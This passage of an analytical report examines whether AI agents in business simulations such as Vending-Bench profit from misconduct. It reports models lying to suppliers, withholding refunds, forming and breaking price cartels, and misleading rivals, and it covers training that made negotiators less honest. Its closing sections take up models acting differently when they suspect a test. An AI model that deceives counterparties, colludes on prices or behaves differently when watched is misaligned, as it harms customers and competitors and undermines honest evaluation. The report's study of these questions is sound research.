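| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds | $10,537 | $7,930 (third) |

The figures for the last three models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The approximate Arena balances for July come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, which reports about $3,200 for Kimi K3, the third competitor in those games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result against competitors, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as the model's solo average.

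Dishonest models did not consistently earn more. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied. GPT-6 Sol made 93% as much and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 behaved badly and did well alone, while Fable 5 also behaved badly but did poorly.

Opus 4.7 made about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5 when each ran a machine alone, but GPT-5.5 made more when the two competed. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won simply by offering lower prices, and quotes Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, calling it "basically clean". However, Andon Labs also found that GPT-5.5 had taken part in some price cartels. In five later Arena games, it refused every invitation to collude.

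Opus 5 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol in the solo test but lost to it in the Arena, where Opus 5's balance was about 37% lower than in the solo test and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 23% lower. In September's games, the drop was 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and only 12% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always decided against it. Refusing to collude clearly did not ruin Opus 5.5, but it faced different rivals from Opus 5, so its smaller drop may have nothing to do with collusion.

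An agent running a machine alone has no competitor to collude with, so price-fixing can't explain any of the solo balances or why Opus 5.5 finished roughly $1,950 behind Opus 5. Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds could have affected those balances.

### What withheld refunds and false quotes were worth

Refunds are the easiest form of misconduct to price. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six runs, the difference per run is:

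($655 − $8.54) / 6 ≈ $108

That is about 1.5% of Opus 5's Arena balance. If Opus 5 had paid as much in refunds as its rival, it would have finished with about $6,890 instead of $7,000, still in second place. This assumes the two models received similar complaints. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty, which seems to have been correct as far as the score went.

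Stock costs much more than refunds, so lying to a supplier about a rival's price can save more than refusing refunds. In one of its solo runs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. On day 6, it told a second supplier that the first one charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price.

Suppose the second supplier would otherwise have charged $1.35 too, and Opus 5.5 sold ten of its sodas a day for the rest of the year:

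$0.35 × 10 sodas × 359 days ≈ $1,260

This would be about 14% of Opus 5.5's average balance, but the sales figure is invented. The lie may also have been unnecessary, because the second supplier might have agreed to $1.00 if the agent had asked without mentioning anyone else.

Other false claims achieved less than they seem to have. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. If that order was for 500 units priced at $1 each before the discount, the claim saved $200, or 2.5% of Opus 4.6's solo balance. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for soft drinks, when the true price was $2.55. Even if the supplier had matched the false price, Grok would have saved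 only 4%.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes honest mistakes. One of Opus 5.5's price lists clearly qualifies. The model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged. It also described a relationship of about three weeks as having lasted "months".

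An agent doesn't need such lies to buy cheaply. According to Andon Labs' leaderboard page, the best models find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers, and they work steadily all year. GPT-6 Astra's result is the strongest evidence that honest buying can be enough, though it doesn't show what Astra would have earned if it had also lied.

### What price-fixing was worth

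Price-fixing makes customers pay more for the same drink. In February's Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water to avoid "a race to the bottom".

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better overall but joined a similar agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1.50 and normally sells for $2.00. A 34% increase raises the price to $2.68 and the profit per drink from $0.50 to $1.18, so the agent could lose more than half its sales and still make more money.

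These profits last only as long as every agent keeps to the agreement, and customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the three agents, all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, sell them for at least $2.15. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026).

The table shows what this could earn if customers buy 30 bottles a day in total, choose the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. The sales figures and price war are invented.

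| Situation | Sol's bottles per day | Profit per bottle | Sol's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges $2.15 | 10 | $0.65 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, rivals $2.15 | 30 | $0.64 | $19.20 |
| Everyone charges $2.14 | 10 | $0.64 | $6.40 |
| Price war at $1.60 | 10 | $0.10 | $1.00 |

Sol gains $12.70 on the first day by breaking the agreement. If its rivals only match its price, it loses 10 cents a day after that. If they start a price war, it loses $5.50 a day compared with keeping the agreement, and by the third day of the war it is worse off. Breaking a truce is profitable when rivals react slowly or mildly, much as cheating in Axelrod's game earns more points when the players are unlikely to meet again.

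Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, Сизов reports, and the next day it sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation. Opus 5 said it would not report Sol, because the move was competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked them to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Sol finished first and Kimi K3 last, so earnings did not consistently rise or fall with the number of broken truces. The counts also depend on how many truces each model made, so a model that broke more of them may still have kept a larger share.

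Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing, and that it earned less than both. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

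Some of the difference may also be because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But Fable 5 also tried to coordinate prices in a share of its emails that was more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's.

A count of explicit agreements can miss other ways of keeping prices high. NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 told a rival it would not join any price-fixing agreement, but privately planned to match its competitors' prices. If the competitors do the same, prices can stay high without an agreement.

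Agents can also gain by weakening their rivals. Opus 4.6 steered competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. Futurism reports that it also sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate rivals at a considerable markup. The bad supplier advice earns money indirectly, because a rival that pays more for stock can't cut its prices as far. The balances don't show how much either tactic contributed.

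### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessor's deception and earned much less, but most of the mistakes that Andon Labs lists have little to do with honesty. This weakens what would otherwise be the strongest evidence that scruples cost money. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning".

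Paying scam suppliers shows gullibility rather than honesty. According to a comment in Backlist, Opus 4.8's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model, also lists poor robustness against adversarial agents as a failing.

Only Opus 4.8's weak bargaining might be a result of better conduct. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted, and it invented quotes. If a drink sells for $2.50, an agent that buys it for $1.00 makes $1.50, and one that pays $2.00 makes 50 cents. Over a year, that difference could explain much of the gap in earnings. The published results don't show how much of Opus 4.7's discount came from false quotes and how much from persistence.

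Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8 at two levels of reasoning effort, with the same instructions about honesty, and the model earned much more at the lower level. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the agent forgot less at that level. At the highest level, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it filled its working memory sooner and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. Two different models vary in many such technical ways, and any of these differences could affect earnings more than a few lies do.

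### Few runs and weak enforcement

The averages are also uncertain. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives Opus 5's solo balance as $11,182 ± $2,094 and GPT-5.6 Sol's as $9,619 ± $1,338. The difference is $1,563. Combining the two margins in the usual way gives:

√(2,094² + 1,338²) ≈ $2,485

The difference is smaller than this, so it isn't statistically significant if the margins are standard errors or 95% intervals. If they are standard deviations, the averages are more precise, but the difference still isn't significant. Luck could explain both the two models' order in the solo test and the $400 gap between them in July's Arena. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished only $164 apart after four games in September.

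Customers and rivals also had no effective way to punish misconduct in July, because management never acted on any report. A platform that forced sellers to pay valid refunds would eliminate Opus 5's saving of about $108 per run, and a fine for price-fixing could exceed what an agent earned from a cartel.

The models paid some attention to whether a penalty was likely. In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether it could be reported for collusion, noted that the rules didn't seem to forbid coordinating prices, and went ahead. In another, it declined because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons for refusing. A model that behaves well mainly to avoid a penalty might change its conduct, and its earnings, if the rules became clearer.

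Some models also reasoned that nobody real would be hurt. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

### Assigning conduct at random

To find out what ruthlessness earns, researchers would have to run the same model many times and randomly choose its rules of conduct. Three rules would cover most of what Andon Labs found:

- whether the agent may invent quotes and other facts when it writes to suppliers
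- whether it must pay valid refund requests
- whether it may agree on prices with rivals

Each of the three rules has two settings, so there are eight combinations. If researchers ran every combination equally often, half of all runs would allow false quotes and half would forbid them, with the same split for the other two rules. Each run would therefore help measure the effects of all three rules. Every combination should face the same suppliers, weather and complaints, to remove some of the differences caused by luck.

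A prompt alone would not be enough to control an agent's conduct, since GPT-5.5 barely changed its behavior when Wang and colleagues told it to exploit other traders. Software could pay valid refunds automatically and block messages that propose a price agreement. Checking quotes would be harder, but a program could compare every quoted price with those in the agent's inbox.

The number of runs needed depends on how much a model's balance varies from one run to the next. Suppose the standard deviation is $1,500. By a standard formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d needs this many runs under each setting of a rule:

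runs = 15.7 × (1,500 / d)²

Reliably detecting a difference of $500 would take about 140 runs with a rule and 140 without it. A year of Vending-Bench costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, so 280 solo runs would cost about $29,000. With GPT-6 Astra, at $810 per run, they would cost about $227,000. With five runs on each side, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about $2,700 or more.

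Based on the formula, detecting a $108 effect from refunds would take about 3,000 runs under each setting. It would be better to add up the unpaid refunds in the logs, as above, and use the experiment to look for larger indirect effects, such as customers who stop buying.

Testing the rule about price agreements requires the Arena, which costs more to run because every game involves several agents. Researchers would also have to vary the rivals' rules, because a ruthless agent's lead may depend on having cooperative rivals, as it may have in Project Swap.

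No one appears to have run this experiment on a year-long business. TechRepublic mentions the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior of every model tested, but that result concerns conduct rather than earnings. Wang and colleagues came closest by restarting copies of one second-hand market under different instructions. Their sellers traded among themselves for weeks rather than a year, and the experiment did not test false quotes to wholesalers or price agreements between rivals.

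## What profit-seeking training and competition select for

A company might train its agent using its profit as the reward, or replace it with a copy of a rival's more profitable agent. If aggressive or dishonest agents earn even slightly more, either process could make such behavior more common without anyone choosing it.

### Training a small model to make a profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The model bargained over cheap goods, as in the group's tests of off-the-shelf models, but with four rounds instead of six. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and did not depend on honesty. The model played each scenario 16 times, and the training favored the attempts that ranked highest.

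The researchers trained the model only as a buyer in some runs and only as a seller in others, each time against an unchanged copy of itself. The trained agent knew both sides' limits, while the copy knew only its own. The table compares the trained agents with untrained ones under two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. It reports price changes as shares of the surplus and honesty on a scale from 0 to 4.

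| Trained role | Algorithm | Change in price | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

If the two limits were $1 apart, a trained buyer would pay about 45 cents less than an untrained one. Training shifted prices in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000, although the model had trained only on goods under $10.

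The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the most the buyer should have paid, so buyers lost money on average. Part of the seller's success therefore came from facing a weak buyer that exceeded its own limit.

Both trained sellers' deal rates also fell, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO, but the sellers still earned more in the situation they had trained for. When neither side knew the other's limit, the sellers got higher prices, but their reported earnings fell by 10% of the surplus with GRPO and 28% with CISPO, apparently because so many negotiations failed.

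The researchers then trained one model to play both roles against itself, and the result favored sellers. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's average earnings rose by 15% of the surplus and the buyer's fell by 22%. Total welfare dropped from 90% of the available surplus to 83% because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The largest welfare loss, 14% of the surplus, occurred when the jointly trained CISPO model sold to an untrained buyer.

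### Whether the trained agents profited from lying

The trained agents were less honest and got better prices, but the better prices may not have come from the dishonesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also ran their no-message test on the trained agents. The table shows how far the average price was from an even split when the buyer knew both limits. Positive numbers mean the price favored the seller.

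| Buyer | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Trained with GRPO | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Trained with CISPO | −0.22 | −0.01 |

Without messages, the CISPO buyer no longer got more than half of the surplus, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to exploit the conversation. But it still did much better than an untrained buyer, and the GRPO buyer did just as well without messages as with them. The offers alone therefore account for at least half of the trained buyers' advantage.

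Without messages, the CISPO seller's prices were just as high, but its deal rate when it knew both limits fell from 76% to 30%. Its messages seem to have made extreme prices easier to accept, and they didn't have to be lies to do this. In one example from joint training, the trained model wrote almost the same bland pleasantries as the untrained one, but its offers went past the other side's limit. Honesty scores may have fallen partly because trained models called more extreme prices fair.

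This fits with the finding that off-the-shelf agents gained little from misleading their counterparts. Those agents had no feedback on which offers and claims made money in this game. Training provided that feedback, and most of the benefit came from tougher offers, though the agents also became less honest. Because no negotiation affected later ones, training could not penalize agents for losing a customer's trust.

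Training on earnings doesn't always produce a tougher bargainer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rates. Reinforcement learning against a stronger model then brought the deal rates back up but reversed some of the gain in surplus. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. They did not measure honesty.

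### Training models to win customers

Sellers can also train agents to write more persuasive advertising. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, write sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers compared two pitches for the same product, chose the one they preferred and explained why. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' reasons.

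The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. In the table, a sales gain of 6.3 points means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time.

| Model | Training | Sales gain | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | +6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Pitches and reasons | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
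| Qwen | Winning pitches | +0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Pitches and reasons | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

According to the study's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The researchers had a model check the same pitches three times, and two of those checks showed no difference between the untrained Llama and the trained version that produced the 14.0% figure.

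The evidence is clearer in a second experiment, which described the simulated customers by age, income and other demographic traits. Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58% when it learned from customers' reasons. But larger sales gains did not consistently come with more deception. Llama gained more sales from the other method (8.8 points versus 7.1) with a much smaller rise in deception, and Qwen gained 7.8 points while its deception rate barely changed, from 1.17% to 1.23%. Most of the improvement in sales probably came from better writing.

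GPT-4o-mini played the customers and chose between the pitches, while GPT-4o judged whether each pitch was misleading by comparing it with the product description. Both are OpenAI models, so the pitches may have been suited to one company's models. More importantly, the customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell when Llama invented a silicone case that wasn't in the description. They also never received the product, so they couldn't return it or complain.

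El and Zou used people to partly check both the simulated readers' preferences and the judge's labels. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. Human labels agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but 20 pitches are too few to validate a difference of three per thousand. The human readers couldn't inspect the products either, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims.

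### Changing agents without retraining them

An agent can also learn from competition by rewriting its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, agents bid for contracts, reviewed one session and revised their strategies. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%, although its instructions did not mention deception.

Agents told to revise their strategies toward honesty also won often, although about 40% of their turns still contained deception. Their strategies carried over less well to new contracts than those revised toward deception. For example, a Qwen model won 67% of the time on new contracts after honesty-guided revision and 100% after deception-guided revision. GPT-4o chose the winners without seeing the bidders' true abilities, so false claims were hard to catch here too.

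Competition can change a population even when no agent in it learns. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave groups of 20 Claude agents arithmetic problems and paid them for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a randomly altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt. The agents never found out how they were paid or how well they had done.

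In one market, wrong answers led to a large fine, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, agents paid for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The second market rewarded short answers rather than wrong ones, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Honesty could decline in a market in the same way if honest agents took longer to close a sale, though this experiment did not test honesty.

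### A market with two types of agent

Replacing less profitable agents with more profitable ones doesn't necessarily raise the market's total earnings. Suppose every agent is either aggressive or scrupulous, and agents meet at random to divide a $10 surplus. The table gives invented average earnings per meeting, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| | Against an aggressive agent | Against a scrupulous agent |
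|---|---|---|
| Aggressive agent earns | $2.00 | $6.50 |
| Scrupulous agent earns | $3.00 | $5.00 |

Two scrupulous agents always split the surplus evenly. Two aggressive agents usually fail to agree, which is why they average only $2.00 each. If x is the share of agents that are aggressive, average earnings are:

aggressive: 2x + 6.5(1 − x) = 6.5 − 4.5x

scrupulous: 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x

The two are equal when 1.5 = 2.5x, so x = 0.6.

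| Share of agents that are aggressive | Aggressive agent earns | Scrupulous agent earns | Average for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 20% | $5.60 | $4.60 | $4.80 |
| 40% | $4.70 | $4.20 | $4.40 |
| 60% | $3.80 | $3.80 | $3.80 |
| 80% | $2.90 | $3.40 | $3.00 |
| 100% | $2.00 | – | $2.00 |

The first aggressive agent in a scrupulous market earns $6.50 while nearly everyone else earns $5.00, so others copy it. Aggression spreads until 60% of agents are aggressive. Beyond that point, aggressive agents meet each other so often that scrupulous ones earn more, and the aggressive share falls back. At 60%, every agent earns $3.80, which is 24% less than in an all-scrupulous market, but no aggressive agent can earn more by becoming scrupulous alone.

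This outcome depends on the $6.50. If walkouts or penalties reduced it below $5.00, an aggressive agent would earn less than a scrupulous one against either type of opponent, and aggression would never spread. The experiments don't settle which case is more realistic. Ruthless agents did slightly better in Project Swap, but warm agents earned more per negotiation in the MIT competition.

### Competition over many generations

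Simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma give a more hopeful result. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which they turned into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds and used the same scoring as Axelrod's tournaments. The table shows the average points per round for strategies that GPT-4o wrote with the simplest prompt.

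| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive strategy earns | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative strategy earns | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Most cooperative strategies resembled Tit for Tat and soon retaliated against an aggressive opponent, so an aggressive agent earned 2.09 points from a cooperative one, compared with the 3.00 a cooperative agent earned from another. If these were the only two types, aggression would earn more than cooperation only once about 78% of agents were aggressive. In the invented market, by contrast, aggression is more profitable than the alternative when it is rare.

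To simulate competition, Willis and colleagues started with 12 agents and repeatedly replaced a random one with a copy of another. Agents with more points were more likely to be copied. Each run continued until all 12 had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The table shows how often the population became entirely aggressive. The ranges cover different models and prompts.

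| Strategies written by | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13–19% | 35–66% | 16–28% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 36–50% | 15–37% | 41–61% |
| Four newer models | 2–27% | 12–65% | 14–40% | 52–77% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

When moves were made without errors, aggressive agents took over less often than they would have by chance. They did better in most cases when each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make it harder to tell attempted exploitation from an accident, so mild aggression can escape retaliation.

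These runs could not have ended in a stable mixture like the one in the two-type market, because an attitude that died out could never return and each run stopped only when one attitude was left.

A market also differs from a repeated dilemma in ways that could help or hurt scrupulous agents. A cooperative player has up to 1,000 rounds to punish an opponent who defects, while a person selling a lamp may meet each buyer only once. Players in the dilemma also see every defection, whereas a buyer may never learn that a rival offer was invented. The results with errors suggest that aggression does better when it is harder to recognize. But a buyer, unlike a player in the dilemma, can leave an aggressive seller for another one, which punishes aggression even if the two never meet again.

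Retaliation is also harder in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. Their agents played in anonymous groups and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a selfish one. In one game, each point contributed became two points, divided equally among all members, so a contributor got back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. In larger groups, the population became mostly selfish and total earnings were low.

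Reputation can make up for some of this by letting agents respond to how others have treated third parties. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents could see their peers' recent behavior in a game about giving to others, but this did not help every model equally. Over several generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents.

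## How far the results carry over to real markets

In a simulated market, the researcher decides who meets whom, what each side knows and what happens after a deal. Real markets differ on all three points. Some of these differences probably make aggression less profitable than in experiments, and others make it more profitable.

### What the experiments leave out

Most two-party experiments assign each agent a counterpart, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gave neither side any alternative to a deal. If Curhan is right that warmth matters less to a counterpart with poor alternatives, the option to leave probably favors friendly agents when their counterparts have other choices, and aggressive agents when they have many alternatives themselves, as a landlord's agent does with thirty applicants for one apartment.

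Repeat custom probably favors friendly agents too, even if customers never notice a bad price. Take the two bicycle sellers' agents again. The aggressive one closes 70% of its negotiations at $6.50 per deal and the friendly one 95% at $4.80, so they earn about the same per negotiation. Suppose that half of the customers who make a deal come back to negotiate again, while those who leave without one never return. If d is the deal rate, g the gain per deal and r the chance that a customer returns after a deal, a new customer is worth:

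L = d × (g + r × L), which gives L = d × g / (1 − d × r)

The friendly agent earns $8.69 per customer and the aggressive one $7.00. To match that, the aggressive agent would need 68% of its customers to return after a deal. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes judging agents by how users' preferences and each agent's market share change over many interactions, which would capture the effect of returning customers on earnings.

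Legal liability mostly affects lies and price-fixing. Agreeing on prices with competitors is a crime in the United States, whereas management in Vending-Bench never acted on a report. An agent's misconduct may also be easier to prove than a person's, because its messages leave a written record and the same false claim may appear in thousands of negotiations. But asking a very high price for a used chair is legal. The law therefore probably makes lying less profitable but has little effect on an agent that only bargains hard.

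The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. People check a house more carefully than a $12 lamp, and they often hire advisers, so a false claim is more likely to fail. But a 2% better price is worth only 24 cents on the lamp and $40,000 on a $2 million supply contract, enough to justify a much longer negotiation. Higher stakes probably increase the reward for patience more than the reward for bluffing.

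Human principals can also check what their agents agree to. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* deliberately left out the safeguards of real procurement systems, such as approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off. These would block many of the loss-making contracts that the older models accepted, so an aggressive agent would gain less from careless counterparts.

Finally, real markets contain a mixture of models, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each model bargain with itself, and every agent in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini. When leading models from different companies met in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. An agent that could tell soft opponents from firm ones could press the soft ones hard and settle quickly with the firm ones. Mixed markets may therefore reward selective aggression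 more than experiments with a single model suggest.

### Stability across models and prompts

The same study is one of the better tests of whether results hold when the model or prompt changes, because it includes older and newer models from each company. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when the same model played both buyer and seller.

| Company | Average buyer's share | Range across its three models |
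|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba | 70% | 53–91% |

The way OpenAI's and Google's models divided the surplus changed little from one generation to the next, while Alibaba's Qwen models varied enormously. A company that replaced one Qwen model with another could get a much better or worse negotiator in a given role without changing the agent's instructions.

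The order of the three companies stayed the same when the researchers replaced free conversation with numerical offers, and also when they removed the cost of delay. Results for individual models changed considerably, though. Without conversation, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's negotiations rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for two of Google's models shifted in the seller's favor. Researchers who tested only GPT-5-mini could have concluded that sellers had the advantage if they allowed conversation, or that buyers did if they allowed only numerical offers.

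Studies also differ on whether buyers or sellers do better. Sellers did better in the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, where the seller named the first price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites an experiment by Hasija and Castillo (2025) in which agents did better as buyers than as suppliers because of anchoring. In the paper's own tests, when models negotiated against themselves, buyers took 53.5% of the surplus on average.

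The cost of delay stated in the prompts affected the agents' shares more than the model did, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment deliberately produced. In a real market, nobody announces this figure. A company that needs parts by Friday can tell its agent to bargain as if it could wait a month, or even to claim that it can. The study found that a principal earns more when the cost of delay given to its agent is chosen well, although the best choice depends on the role and the model. The main experiment could not show what a false claim of patience would earn, because each agent knew the other's cost of delay.

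The advantage of a more capable model is also less general than Anthropic's comparisons between Claude models suggest. Qwen3-Max is highly capable, but it was the weakest seller against other companies' leading models, so using such a model does not guarantee a good price.

Some broader results have held up when tested again. Warm agents earned more in both rounds of the MIT competition, and Anthropic found in both of its markets that the model mattered more than the instructions. Zúñiga Bolívar tested newer models and largely reproduced the earlier results for competing strategies.

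The behavior of particular models has been less stable than the effects of cheating. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, responded very differently to the same exploitative prompt. Results about how often models cheat therefore go out of date faster than results about what happens when one side cheats.

### How good the measurements are

Prices and agreements are the most reliable measurements. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-4o-mini extracted the final terms from each conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the extraction for a sample of 300 negotiations. The two models agreed every time on whether there was a deal and disagreed about the payment in only one of 276 deals.

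Scores for style and honesty are less reliable, as the differences between judges in the Edinburgh experiments showed. Random errors in a score make its effect look smaller than it is. In the simplest case:

estimated effect = true effect × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences. If the warmth scores had a reliability of 0.8, a true gain of $3.75 would look like $3.00. Scoring errors distort the results more when they depend on the price. If a judge tends to call a seller dishonest because its price is high, dishonesty will seem profitable even if lying earns the seller nothing extra.

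Large numbers of negotiations can give a false impression of precision. Each agent in the final round of the MIT competition negotiated 392 times per scenario, but those results all came from one person's prompt and tended to resemble one another. A standard formula converts m related results into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them:

equivalent number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

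With a modest correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, 392 negotiations carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. More negotiations would measure the existing prompts more precisely, but showing whether friendly prompts generally do better would require prompts from more authors. Similarly, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ran 9,840 negotiations but compared only three companies.

Experimenters also assign each side an exact limit, whereas real principals are often unsure of theirs. An agent told that $60 is the minimum for a lamp may walk away from $58, although the owner would gladly have accepted it. In an experiment, this counts as correct behavior, so the results probably understate what principals lose when their agents refuse to go past a stated limit.

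Simulated customers may also respond unrealistically. *MiniCorp* (2026), which describes a simulated company for training and testing business agents, argues that simulated customers and competitors must respond to business decisions as real ones would, and on the same timescale. Otherwise, an agent can learn tactics that work only in the simulation, even without looking for a loophole. For example, if simulated buyers never complain about false advertising, an agent trained for profit will tend to advertise falsely. Researchers could test for unrealistic responses by comparing how quickly simulated and real customers leave after a price increase or a bad purchase.

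### Whether agents suspect a test

Agents sometimes work out that a market isn't real, and this could change how they behave. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines models in simulated cybersecurity tasks, describes two ways this can distort a test. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do in reality, which makes the test overstate misconduct, while one that thinks researchers are checking its conduct may behave better than usual, which makes the test understate it.

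The clearest figures on how models act when they suspect a test come from outside bargaining. In *SayDo* (2026), models received hazardous tasks to carry out with a robot. Their visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single response, and in 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

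This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer, because a model that reasons carefully enough to notice a test may also be more likely to notice a hazard. If the 15-point difference were entirely due to suspicion, and 6% of cases were affected, the measured rate of unsafe behavior would be about one percentage point too low. The error could be larger if models often suspect a test without writing it down.

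Suspecting that a task is a test can also lead a model to behave badly. In one pouring task, a model considered that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, but then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. Similarly, if an agent in a business simulation is told that only its bank balance counts, it may conclude that the test is about making money and that nobody will mind if it lies.

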